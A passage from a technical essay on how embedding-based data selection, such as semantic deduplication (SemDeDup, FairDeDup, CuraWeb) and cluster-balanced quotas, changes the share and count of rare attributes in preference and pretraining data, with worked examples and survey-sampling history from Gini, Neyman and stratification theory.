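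Meng found an even smaller correlation, about −0.005, between supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 US election and reporting that support in a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400.

In a small pool, chance can produce a correlation of this size. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from the example pool would keep 21 carriers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a result of 15 would not be very surprising. If the pool and the sample were both 100 times as large, a random sample would keep 2,100 carriers on average, with a standard deviation of 43. Equal quotas would keep about 1,500, which is far too few for chance to explain.

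### Attributes unrelated to the embedding

Selection does not necessarily remove attributes that embeddings reflect poorly. If an attribute is equally common in every part of the embedding space, the covariance in the identity is zero, so the attribute's expected share stays the same, as it would under random sampling.

Suppose that 2% of annotators prefer answers that admit uncertainty, and that they judge the same mix of prompts and responses as everyone else. If the embeddings don't reflect their choices, a rule that selects by embedding is no more or less likely to select their pairs than anyone else's. Selecting for variety in topic and wording therefore doesn't help keep their reason for preferring an answer in the data. A deterministic rule has no repeated draws to average over, so for such a rule the argument must assume that the attribute was distributed across pairs independently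 of their embeddings.

Few attributes are likely to be so evenly distributed. An attribute that has little influence on the distance between embeddings can still be more common in dense regions, because people who have it ask about different things than other people do. Stating an age of 79 barely moved the embedding of the runner's question about ibuprofen. But if older people ask more often about medicines, and questions about medicines form a dense region, equal quotas will reduce the share of older people. This can happen even when the text doesn't mention age. If older annotators mainly judged the most common type of prompt, their judgments would lose share too.

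Dialect could behave similarly. The matched sentences in *The Dialect Tax* lay very close to their standard versions, so a dialect request about a common subject probably lies among many standard requests. Language can have the opposite effect. German and French texts were strongly separated in the embeddings that Fan and colleagues studied, so a few French prompts in a mostly English pool could form a sparse region of their own. Equal quotas would then raise the share of French and lower that of the dialect. These predictions are based on where other texts lie in embedding space, and testing them would require measuring where the dialect and French prompts lie in an actual preference pool.

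They also assume a rule that undersamples dense regions, as many diversity methods do. *TADS* (2026), a selector for multimodal training data, includes a factor that favours examples from small clusters. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), by contrast, uses proportional quotas to keep each cluster's share of a code dataset nearly constant, and reports that a competing selector, Cherry, oversampled dense regions. A rule like Cherry's would increase the share of attributes concentrated in dense regions.

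### Losing share and losing count

Selection can raise an attribute's share while discarding most of its examples. When 200 of the 210 carriers are in the sparse region, equal quotas raise the share from 2.1% to 5.1% but keep only about 51 carriers. The share determines how much of the average training loss comes from these pairs, but their number limits how many different situations they can cover. If the attribute is a disclosed age over 75, for example, 51 pairs can involve at most 51 combinations of age, medical history and question, however much weight each pair receives in training.

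For very rare attributes, the expected share can be misleading. Suppose that only five pairs in a pool of 10,000 carry an attribute and a team draws 1,000 pairs at random. Each carrier has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance of losing all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. There is a 33% chance of keeping exactly one and an 8% chance of keeping two or more. The expected share is still 0.05%, the same as in the pool, but the share in any single draw is either zero or at least 0.1%. A retention ratio of 1 therefore describes the average over many draws, not the one draw the team makes. The pool would need 29 carriers for a 95% chance of keeping at least one.

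A selection can also lower an attribute's overall share while keeping more of its carriers from a sparse region. In the original example pool, a random sample keeps one of the ten carriers in the sparse region on average and misses all ten about 35% of the time. Equal quotas keep 2.5 on average and miss all ten about 6% of the time, but the expected number of carriers from the dense region falls from 20 to 12.5.

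If the ten sparse carriers are older people with unusual questions, the team might reasonably accept a lower overall share to keep some of them. The drop from 2.1% to 1.5% matters more if the purpose is to represent how often older people's needs differ from younger people's. Weighting the selected pairs could restore the pool share on average, since every pair had a positive inclusion probability, but it could not recover the discarded examples.

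### Gini, Galvani and Neyman

Statisticians faced a similar problem in the 1920s. Italy was about to process a new census and planned to destroy the family records from the 1921 census. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose about 15% of the old records to keep for future research. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) describes how they chose. They decided to keep complete districts and calculated that a random sample of districts was unlikely to come close to the national average income. They therefore deliberately chose 29 of the 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the country's on seven characteristics, such as the birth rate.

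Statisticians later called this a balanced sample, meaning that the averages of chosen control variables are equal, or nearly equal, in the sample and the population (Särndal, 2011, *The 2010 Morris Hansen Lecture*). Gini and Galvani achieved this for their seven controls, but the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. The distributions matched even less well, including those of the controls. A sample can have the right average birth rate and still contain too few districts where the rate is very high or very low.

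Neyman objected that Gini and Galvani's method assumed a straight-line relationship between the controls and whatever a researcher wanted to measure. When he plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from straight. If the assumption failed, the estimates could be biased, and a researcher would need extensive further work to find out by how much.

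The size of the districts made matters worse. Their populations ranged from about 30,000 to about a million, so a sample of millions of people still depended on only 29 choices. Neyman compared this to a gambler who stakes £100 on a single bet with even odds instead of placing a hundred bets of £1. A team that keeps or discards entire clusters of preference pairs takes a similar risk, because its sample depends on only a few decisions, however many pairs each cluster contains.

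Neyman recommended stratified random sampling as a general method, with units as small as practical. For a study of Polish workers, he advised dividing the country into 113 strata. These contained 123,383 small census districts averaging about 250 people each, and the study drew 1,621 of these districts. Random sampling could still give a poor result, but the researchers could calculate how large an error to expect without knowing in advance how the workers' characteristics were related.

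As with Gini and Galvani's sample, controlling the characteristics that an embedding measures does not guarantee control over others. But Gini and Galvani wanted a miniature of Italy, whereas diversity selection deliberately exaggerates the variety in the pool. Neyman allowed an exception that favours such exaggeration, because a researcher studying how one quantity changes with another can learn more by choosing cases in which the second varies widely. Training a reward model is more like this task than like a census, since the model has to learn how preferences depend on prompts and responses. This is a good argument for spreading the selected pairs across topics and kinds of response, but it does not extend to attributes that the spread leaves out. If the better answer depends on the user's age, choosing pairs that vary in topic will not necessarily provide more variation in age.

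Galvani later preferred random selection. Langel and Tillé (2011), in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*, recount his 1951 argument that a purposive sample can be representative only for the characteristics used to choose it. They also describe ways to combine balance with randomness. Frank Yates proposed starting with a random sample, drawing further units at random and swapping each one in if it improved the balance. More recent methods build the balance into the random draw itself. Balancing can then make estimates more precise even for a characteristic that wasn't used to balance the sample, if it correlates with those that were. A team could spread its selection over the embedding space in the same way, while giving every pair a known and positive inclusion probability. Attributes that correlate with the embedding would then vary less from one draw to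 the next, while the others would vary about as much as in a random sample.

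## Semantic deduplication

Semantic deduplication removes near-copies, so the chance that an example is kept depends on how many near-copies it has. An attribute tends to make up a smaller share of the data after deduplication when the examples that have it are near-copies of many examples that lack it.

*SEDD* (2025), which describes a fast deduplication system, cites earlier findings that removing duplicates improves a language model's predictions on new text, and that near-duplicates shared between training and test sets inflate test scores. Older methods look for shared strings of words, while embedding-based methods also catch reworded copies and texts that merely resemble each other.

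### SemDeDup step by step

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set out the procedure that many later systems follow:

1. A pretrained model embeds every example. For web text, this was a language model with 125 million parameters.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters, 50,000 of them for the image collection LAION-440M and 11,000 for the text collection C4.
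3. Within each cluster, the procedure computes the cosine similarity of every two examples. Those above a set threshold count as semantic duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the example least similar to the cluster's centre and removes the rest.

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, lists essentially the same steps.

Clustering saves computation. Comparing every pair among 440 million images would take about 10¹⁷ comparisons, and 50,000 clusters of equal size reduce that number 50,000-fold. But the procedure keeps both near-copies when they fall into different clusters. Abbas and colleagues estimate that it found about 95% of the duplicates when it kept 63% of the images, and 89% when it kept 40%.

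The threshold mostly depends on how much data the team wants to keep. Abbas and colleagues adjusted it by hand for each dataset until the desired amount remained. A threshold of 0.97 kept 72% of LAION-440M, and one of about 0.88 kept half. At high thresholds, the groups consisted of crops and recoloured copies of one picture, but as the threshold fell, they increasingly contained different pictures of similar things.

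In C4, the first duplicates to appear were templated documents that differed in only a few words, such as a place or a name. Removing most of them makes sense when they are boilerplate. But the runners' questions about ibuprofen were also identical except for one detail, and their similarity of 0.98 would put them in one group at a threshold of 0.95.

The method did well on average scores. A model trained on half of LAION-440M lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Models trained on 80% of the documents in C4 matched a model trained on the 96% that an older, word-based method kept.

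### Which example stays

Abbas and colleagues also tested the fourth step by training models on three versions of LAION-440M, each cut to 40% of its original size. Accuracy on ImageNet was 66.90% when they kept the example least similar to the centre, 66.73% when they kept the most similar one and 66.90% when they kept a random one. If the choice hardly affects average accuracy, a team can base it on something else, and most have kept the example they consider best. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video that keeps the copy with the highest resolution and removes about 30% of the training data.

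*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta semantically deduplicated the dialogues it used to train Llama 3 after pretraining. Meta clustered complete dialogues with RoBERTa, an older text encoder, and sorted each cluster by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. It then worked down each list, keeping a dialogue only if its highest similarity to the dialogues "seen so far" in the cluster was below a threshold. The report does not give the threshold's value.

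The phrase "seen so far" affects which dialogues are kept when A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C are not similar enough to count as duplicates. If they rank in that order, the rule keeps A and removes B. Read literally, "seen so far" includes B, so the rule also removes C, even though nothing resembling C remains. A rule that compared each dialogue only with those already kept would keep C. The report's wording doesn't make clear which rule the code used.

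Ranking also removes chance from the selection. A carrier in a group of near-copies is kept only if it has the highest score. If the quality scorer gives lower scores to non-standard English, a request in dialect will almost always be dropped in favour of its standard version. If the difficulty scorer gives a higher score to a 79-year-old runner's question because it needs more care, that question will be kept. The effect on a tail attribute therefore depends on two scoring models, whose behaviour a team cannot infer from the encoder or the threshold.

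### The chance that a carrier survives

If deduplication keeps one member of each group at random, the only example in a group with a rare attribute survives with probability $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of its near-duplicates. This probability is 50% with one near-duplicate and 5% with 19.

A separate invented pool of 3,000 preference pairs has 100 groups of 20 near-duplicates, each group containing one carrier, and 1,000 pairs without duplicates, 20 of them carriers. The pool has 120 carriers in total, or 4%. Deduplication keeps one pair per group and all 1,000 single pairs. On average, 100 × 1/20 = 5 carriers survive from the groups, and all 20 survive among the single pairs. The deduplicated pool then has 25 carriers in 1,100 pairs, or about 2.3%, for a retention ratio of 0.57.

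The general rule follows from treating a single pair as a group of one. If group $g$ has $n_g$ pairs and $c_g$ carriers, a random choice keeps a carrier from it with probability $c_g/n_g$. With $G$ groups in all,

$$\text{expected share after deduplication} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{c_g}{n_g}$$

The share in the pool gives each group a weight proportional to its size, whereas the share after deduplication gives all groups the same weight. This is the covariance identity again, with an inclusion probability of $1/n_g$. The attribute loses share if its carriers are concentrated in large groups and gains share if they are concentrated in small ones, as happens when the same 120 carriers lie elsewhere:

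| Where the carriers are | Pairs kept | Expected carriers kept | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in groups, 20 single | 1,100 | 25 | 2.3% |
| 80 in groups, 40 single | 1,100 | 44 | 4.0% |
| 20 in groups, 100 single | 1,100 | 101 | 9.2% |
| As in the first row, but the encoder separates carriers from their groups | 1,200 | 120 | 10.0% |

The share stays at 4% when a third of the carriers are single, because a third of the whole pool is single. In the last row, the attribute affects the distance enough to put each carrier below the threshold. Each of the 100 groups then loses its carrier and shrinks to 19 pairs, while the carrier survives as a single pair. A stricter threshold could have the same effect.

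With a ranking like Llama 3's, the result in the first row depends on how carriers score relative to their near-duplicates. If carriers always score lower, deduplication keeps only the 20 single carriers, or 1.8% of the selected set. If they always score higher, it keeps all 120, or 10.9%.

The attribute's share can fall without any loss of information. Suppose the 100 carriers in groups filled five whole groups of 20 instead of being spread over 100 groups. Five would still survive, and the share would still fall to 2.3%, but if the members of each group repeat one another, those five preserve everything the 100 contained. When each carrier is the only one in its group, on average 95 of the 100 situations in which the attribute mattered disappear.

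A carrier can also differ from its near-duplicates in the judgment itself. Suppose 20 annotators see nearly the same prompt and responses, and 19 prefer the short answer while one prefers the cautious one. The Bradley–Terry model would turn this 95% majority into a score difference of about 2.9. After deduplication, only one judgment remains, usually the majority's, and the data contain no record of the disagreement.

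### FairDeDup

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, measured what SemDeDup did to groups of people in images, and proposed a different rule for choosing which example to keep. They first deduplicated FACET, a collection in which reviewers had labelled people's apparent gender, skin tone and age. They repeated the clustering with ten random seeds and averaged the share of the data outside the majority class for each attribute:

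| Images | Outside the largest gender class | Outside the largest age class | Outside the largest skin-tone class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 32.92% | 44.74% | 51.28% |
| Kept by SemDeDup | 31.91% | 43.62% | 50.46% |
| Kept by FairDeDup | 32.29% | 44.06% | 51.06% |

SemDeDup lowered all three shares only slightly, with retention ratios between 0.97 and 0.98. FairDeDup recovered somewhat more than a third of the loss for gender and age and about three quarters for skin tone. Its advantage over SemDeDup was statistically significant, but the ten runs varied only the clustering of one collection, so they don't measure how the result would vary between collections. The minority classes are also far from rare. "Minority" here means everyone outside the largest class, and for skin tone that group is more than half the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attribute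 carried by 2% of a pool.

Slyman and colleagues then trained three CLIP-style image-and-text models, one on all the LAION-400M images they could still download, one on the half SemDeDup kept, and one on the half FairDeDup kept. On six standard benchmarks, neither model trained on half the data differed from the full-data model by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Two tests measured fairness. The first compared how often the models recognised 52 occupations and other roles in FACET for different groups. The second searched the FairFace collection with 240 captions, such as one asking for a photo of a smart person, and compared the make-up of the first 1,000 faces with that of the collection. Over- and under-representation are each the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of those faces and its share of the collection, for the group most affected. Lower is better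 throughout.

| Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition gap by gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Same, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Recognition gap by skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Same, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Gap between middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Same, worst role | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
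| Gap between middle-aged and older, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Same, worst role | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |
| Search: over-representation by gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Search: under-representation by gender | 0.159 | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| Search: over-representation by race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Search: under-representation by race | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.513 |
| Search: over-representation by age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |
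| Search: under-representation by age | 0.618 | 0.702 | 0.647 |

SemDeDup made every measure for gender worse. In the searches, the less favoured gender fell from about 85% of its proportional share to about 80%. The results for skin tone, race and age were mixed. The gaps between age groups narrowed slightly, even though SemDeDup had reduced the share of minority age groups in FACET. Small changes in the data therefore have no simple relationship to changes in the model.

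It is also unclear how much of the change came from SemDeDup's choices. All three models made 16 passes over their data, so the two trained on half the data took half as many steps. The study did not include a model trained on a random half, which would have shown how much of the damage came from less data and less training.

FairDeDup changes only the fourth step. Slyman and colleagues defined the groups they wanted to protect as 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. They wrote three captions for each combination and averaged the captions' embeddings into one prototype. Within each cluster, the algorithm tracks the average similarity of the images kept so far to each prototype. From each new group of duplicates, it keeps the image most similar to the prototype with the lowest average. FairDeDup improved on SemDeDup in 12 of the table's 14 rows for the trained models,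 though some of the gains were tiny, such as 0.004 for the average recognition gap by gender. In the other two rows, which both concern age, it did worse than both SemDeDup and the full data.

Slyman and colleagues warn that the selection inherits the encoder's biases. The prototypes reflect how society tends to picture a group, which may not match how the people in the images identify. The algorithm also processes each cluster separately, so it can't balance male and female dancers if the encoder puts them into different clusters.

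For preference data, the larger problem is that the rule depends on the encoder. It can favour the 79-year-old runner's prompt over the 24-year-old's only if the older runner's prompt is measurably more similar to a description such as "a question from an elderly person". Text encoders often represent this kind of similarity weakly. A classifier trained on labelled prompts could replace the prototypes when the attribute is decodable. Neither approach would help with an unusual reason for preferring an answer, because the reason appears in neither response.

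*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) presents FairDeDup alongside SemDeDup as a technique for language-model data, though Slyman and colleagues tested FairDeDup on images. The deployed systems described here adopted SemDeDup. Those that changed its fourth step chose which duplicate to keep by resolution or by quality and difficulty. More recent work on text has instead tried to identify duplicates more accurately.

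### How often near-duplicates are not duplicates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, built a collection of English web text with two trillion tokens and checked their duplicates before removing them. They had the language model GPT-4o label pairs of documents at different levels of similarity, and they compared four encoders on the results. EmbeddingGemma-300M did best. They then replaced the usual threshold with a softer rule, for which they report these error rates:

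| Cosine similarity | Points per match | Error rate, single matches | Error rate, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.03% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.89% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.13% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.70% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.49% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.45% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.37% |

Li and colleagues call these false-positive rates, a term that normally means the share of genuine non-duplicates that a rule flags. Here, they appear to be the share of matches in each band that GPT-4o did not consider duplicates. If so, at least a third of the matches at a threshold of 0.95 would be wrong, however they were spread across the upper four bands. Even among documents with a similarity of 0.99 or more, over a third of the matches were wrong.

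The two columns of rates may not be directly comparable, because the first covers matches between two documents and the second covers decisions that combine several matches. Both also rely on GPT-4o's judgment. If GPT-4o labeled two questions as duplicates despite a different age, removing the older runner's question would count as correct.

The soft rule gives each document a running score. Every match with a document already under consideration adds the points listed in the table, and the rule removes a document once its score reaches 10. No single match is worth more than 8 points, so removal takes at least two matches. Li and colleagues wanted to protect specialised technical documents, which share so much terminology that a single high similarity is weak evidence of duplication. A separate, stricter check resolves the closest matches within each batch before the soft rule applies.

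This helps documents with few close neighbours much more than it helps a lone carrier among many close neighbours. If all the pairs in one of the earlier example's groups of 20 have similarities of 0.985 to one another, and the rule processes them one at a time, keeping the first pair adds seven points to each of the other 19. The second pair has only seven points, so it stays too, which brings the remaining 18 up to 14 points and removes them. Two pairs survive instead of one, and the carrier's chance of surviving rises from 5% to 10%. Across the whole example, the expected result is 30 carriers in 1,200 pairs, or 2.5%, compared with 2.3% under the hard rule and 4% in the pool.

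CuraWeb's figures show that a subject can lose share at this step even with the soft rule. Documents on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) made up 25.11% of the collection after word-based deduplication and 19.49% after semantic deduplication. The whole collection shrank from 7.97 billion to 6.42 billion documents, so the rule removed roughly 37% of the STEM documents and 13% of the rest. The share of mathematics fell from 1.789% to 1.546%, and the share of code fell from 0.915% to 0.847%.

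Some of these documents were surely redundant. Li and colleagues found large groups of pages that differed only in a number or a place, such as salary calculators for each state, and many extra duplicates in mathematics and physics. Later stages that favoured valuable content raised the STEM share to 33.58%, but they could draw only on the documents left after deduplication.

The paper measures diversity by the entropy of the distribution over 26 subject areas, which is highest when all areas have equal shares. After deduplication, it fell only from 4.427 to 4.417 bits. Li and colleagues take this stability as evidence that deduplication did not suppress particular subjects. But entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which subject has which share. A collection that goes from 60% science and 40% sport to 40% science and 60% sport has the same entropy. And since STEM cuts across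 several of the 26 areas, its share can change a good deal while theirs change little.

### The benefits, and what average scores can detect

Removing duplicates still helped CuraWeb. When Li and colleagues left out semantic deduplication and kept everything else the same, the resulting model performed worse.

The benefit of semantic deduplication may grow with model size. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 web texts and an altered version of each, such as a translation into French or Chinese. They compared the directions in which training on the original and on the altered version would change a model's parameters. In small models, the two directions were often no more alike than those for unrelated texts. In more capable models, they were clearly more alike, so training on a semantic duplicate increasingly resembled training on the same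 text twice.

A second experiment trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on repeated documents from limited pools. Repetition did more harm as training compute increased. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they repeated documents exactly, which they describe as a worst case.

This is good evidence for removing texts that mean the same thing. It doesn't show that texts above a similarity threshold mean the same thing, because every altered version was meant to preserve the meaning and none changed a fact such as an age. The translation example also shows that whether a text is redundant depends on its purpose. A French version of an English text may add little when teaching a model about kidneys, but it may be the version to keep when teaching the model how French speakers want their medical questions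 answered.

The evidence closest to alignment data comes from *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025). The team, at Ant Group, embedded the prompts and responses in its instruction data, which trains a model on example answers before any preference training. Removing the 10 to 20% that were most similar did not harm the model's core capabilities. Much of the redundancy was in synthetic code data, where generators tend to repeat a few patterns. When the team added repeated prompts with different responses to its preference data for DPO, performance fell slightly. This is a reason to prefer varied prompts, but adding repeats that the team generated itself differs from removing similar requests from different people.

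An average over core capabilities could easily hide a tail loss. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 20 depend on the attribute, and deduplication reduces accuracy on those 20 from 80% to 60%. The model gets four more questions wrong, and its overall score drops from 80% to 79.6%. That drop is well within sampling error, since the standard error of a score of 80% on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 percentage points. A team would need about 160,000 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point drop at the 5% significance level. If every question depended on the attribute, the team would need only about 80 questions for each model. Giving both models the same questions would reduce both numbers, but the first would still be much larger.

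The image experiments contain real cases of this. When SemDeDup kept 63% of the data, the average accuracy of Abbas and colleagues' model over 24 tasks rose from 54.1% to 55.7%, but its accuracy at classifying aerial photographs fell from 57.9% to 51.5%. Training on a random 60% of the data caused almost the same fall, so the smaller dataset is a more likely cause than the choice of images, but the average hid the loss whatever its cause. In Slyman and colleagues' experiment, SemDeDup changed accuracy on ImageNet by 0.2 percentage points but widened the worst recognition gap between genders by 14%.

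## Balancing the sample across clusters

Cluster balancing sets a target for how much of each subject remains, which deduplication does not. A team embeds the pool, sorts the embeddings into clusters (usually with k-means) and gives each cluster a quota, which it fills with members of that cluster chosen at random or by a score. Survey statisticians would call this stratified sampling, with the clusters as strata. They use "cluster sampling" to mean keeping a few whole clusters and dropping the rest, as Gini and Galvani did with Italian districts.

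### Proportional, square-root and equal quotas

A proportional quota gives each cluster the same share of the sample as it has of the pool. An equal quota gives every cluster the same number of places. A square-root quota lies between them: a cluster four times as large as another gets twice as many places. Treating the two regions of the example pool as clusters and drawing 1,000 pairs at random within the quotas gives these results:

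| Quota rule | Places, dense cluster | Places, sparse cluster | Expected carriers | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 800 | 200 | 21 | 1.00 |
| Square-root | 667 | 333 | about 18 | 0.87 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 15 | 0.71 |

Under all three rules, a cluster's quota is proportional to its size raised to a power $a$, which is 1, ½ or 0. A pair's inclusion probability is then proportional to its cluster's size raised to the power $a-1$. Lowering $a$ moves places from large clusters to small ones, which reduces this attribute's share of the sample because most pairs with the attribute are in the large cluster. An attribute concentrated in the small cluster would make up a larger share.

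Small clusters often can't fill an equal quota. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater recordings, therefore takes $c$ examples from each cluster, or the whole cluster if it is smaller. It chooses the cap $c$ that brings the sample as close as possible to the desired total. For 5,000 pairs from the example pool, the cap is 3,000. The sample then includes all 2,000 sparse pairs and 3,000 of the 8,000 dense ones, with 85 expected carriers (1.7%). Equal quotas therefore have less effect as the sample grows, and none when the team keeps every pair.

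A team can also tune its quotas to improve validation results. In *CLIVO*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected 100,000 image-and-text instructions from a pool of 8 million. They made 100 copies of the model they planned to fine-tune and briefly trained each copy on a different cluster. To test a set of quotas, they merged the copies in proportion to the quotas and measured the merged model's loss on validation examples. They then adjusted the quotas to reduce that loss. When they filled the quotas by drawing at random within each cluster, the final models averaged 69.20 across four targets, compared with 66.99 for a random sample of the whole pool.

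The learned quotas were uneven. When the target was general visual understanding, 73% of the places went to one cluster, typified by short visual questions, while a cluster typified by bounding-box coordinates got none. For three of the four targets, the allocation was about as concentrated as an even split over three or four clusters. If an attribute appears only in clusters with no places, it disappears from the sample, even as the target score rises. Wang and colleagues chose these quotas to serve particular capabilities, and a team setting quotas this way for preference data would need to decide whether to include rare attributes among its targets.

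### What a quota leaves to chance

Clusters reflect only the differences captured by the encoder's distances. The questions from the 24-year-old and the 79-year-old runner land in the same cluster, so a quota can fix how many questions about medicines the sample includes but not how many come from older people. Suppose a cluster of 100 such questions has one from a 79-year-old and a quota of 10. Drawing 10 at random will always fill the quota, but it will leave that question out nine times in ten.

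Some pipelines remove information before they cluster. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes a pipeline for retrieval models that embedded document pages as 3,072-number vectors, reduced them to the 50 directions with the most variance, and sampled uniformly from 14 clusters. This is a sensible way to balance broad domains, but an attribute with little variance, like sentiment in many text encoders, could lose much of its remaining influence in the reduction.

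Stratifying by clusters does very little harm to such attributes, at least with proportional quotas. The proof comes from research on citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly chosen people who deliberate on public policy. An organiser can balance a panel by gender or region but not by unrecorded opinions. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) examines how balancing on known characteristics affects the representation of an unknown group.

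In a very large pool, the answer takes one line of algebra. Let $n$ be the size of the sample, $p$ the attribute's share of the pool, $p_g$ its share of cluster $g$, and $N_g/N$ that cluster's share of the pool. A simple random sample has a variance of $np(1-p)$ in its number of carriers. With proportional quotas, the variance is

$$n\left[p(1-p) - \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}(p_g-p)^2\right]$$

The sum can't be negative, so the variance can't rise. It falls a lot when some clusters consist mostly of carriers and others have almost none, and it stays the same when every cluster has the same share of carriers.

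In the example pool, 2.5% of one cluster and 0.5% of the other have the attribute, but this difference accounts for only 0.3% of the attribute's variance. With a proportional quota, the number of carriers in the sample therefore still has a standard deviation of about 4.3, as it does in a simple random sample. If the encoder had put all 210 carriers in a cluster of their own, the quota would keep exactly 21 of them every time.

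### The theorem and its conditions

Real pools are finite, which makes the result slightly weaker. Benadè and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{stratified}) \leq \frac{N-1}{N-n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{simple random})$$

for any group whatsoever. For Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, the factor is about 1.00003. A team that keeps 1,000 of 10,000 pairs takes a much larger fraction of its pool, so the factor is 1.11, which allows the standard deviation to rise by about 5%.

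The variance can rise because a simple random sample never draws the same pair twice, which slightly lowers its variance when it takes a sizeable part of the pool. Drawing one pair from each of 1,000 clusters of ten loses that benefit. If no cluster had more than one of the 210 carriers, the variance would be 18.9 instead of 18.5, an increase of 2%.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Every pair has the same inclusion probability.
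- The draws within each cluster are random.
- Each cluster is large enough to deserve at least one place, which means at least ten pairs when the team keeps one in ten.
- The team rounds fractional quotas by a particular method.

To round each cluster's share to a whole number of places, the team lines up all the pairs by cluster and divides the line into 1,000 blocks of ten. Each block supplies one place. When a block contains pairs from two clusters, the team gives the place to one of them at random, with probability proportional to its share of the block. Other rounding methods can add far more variance, because they may give all the leftover places to clusters with similar members.

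Equal quotas violate the first condition. In the example pool, they give a sparse pair four times the inclusion probability of a dense one. The number of carriers varies less than in a random sample, with a standard deviation of 3.6, but its average is 15 instead of 21, a drop that a bound on variance does not prevent.

Benadè and colleagues also tested their approach on answers to the US General Social Survey. They simulated panels of 50 and measured how well different strata represented people with attitudes the designers had not seen. Strata that one of the researchers built by hand did best, and for several attitudes they helped more than adding four seats to the panel would have. Strata from k-means came second overall, but for several attitudes they did no better than a simple division by gender and race.

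The gains varied with the attitude being measured. In a large population, the hand-built strata for 2016 would have reduced the variance by 14.9% for support of government action on income inequality, but by only 3.7% for the view that the country spent too little on parks. The clusters used demographic data and survey answers, which are probably more informative about political attitudes than a prompt's embedding is about its author. For preference data, the theorem is a reason to expect little harm from proportional quotas, but it doesn't guarantee much benefit.

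No equal-chance rule can avoid this dependence. Benadè and colleagues proved that if one such rule has a lower variance than another for some group, it has a higher variance for some other group. Whether embedding clusters help therefore depends on whether they correlate with the attribute.

### The number of clusters

The number of clusters doesn't affect the expected number of carriers when quotas are proportional and draws are random, but it can matter a great deal when quotas are equal. Suppose k-means divides the example pool into ten clusters of 1,000 pairs, eight in the dense region and two in the sparse one. An equal quota of 100 per cluster gives every pair a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and the expected number of carriers returns to 21. Equal quotas now sample each region in proportion to its size, because the dense region has four times as many clusters as the sparse one.

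K-means tends to put more centres where there are more examples, which is a common problem for teams that want to flatten a distribution. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo and colleagues (2024) addressed this by applying k-means repeatedly, in a hierarchy, to build large, diverse and balanced datasets for models that learn without labels. The first round clusters the examples, and each later round clusters the centres from the round before. Sampling then divides the places among the broadest clusters first, and divides each cluster's share among the smaller clusters within it.

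In the example, a second round might group the eight dense centres together and the two sparse ones together. Each group would get 500 places, so every dense cluster would get about 63 and every sparse one 250. The expected number of carriers would fall to 15 again because the hierarchy shifts places from dense clusters to sparse ones, as its designers intended.

Later systems have adopted the method for sound and images. *MarineSet* uses four levels, with 6,000, 400, 40 and 10 clusters, to balance recordings from many ocean environments. *IronViT* (2026) first removes images too similar to others and then applies hierarchical balanced sampling to the rest. Using both steps could reduce an attribute's share twice, first if the images with that attribute have many near-copies and again if they are in a large cluster.

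*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) takes fewer examples from large clusters and more from small ones, as other balancing methods do, but draws a new sample in each epoch, or pass through the data. With equal quotas in the example pool, each epoch would still have 15 carriers on average, but over three epochs the model would see about 41 different carriers instead of the same 15. Redrawing therefore recovers much of the variety that a fixed selection discards, but it doesn't restore the attribute's share of the data.

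A finer clustering can also isolate an attribute if the encoder represents it strongly enough. Suppose the 200 dense carriers formed a third cluster of their own. With MarineSet's cap, equal quotas would keep all 200 of them, along with 400 pairs from each of the other two clusters. The sample would then have about 202 carriers, or 20%, almost ten times their share of the pool. Depending on where k-means draws its boundaries, the same rule can instead cut an attribute's share by 29%.

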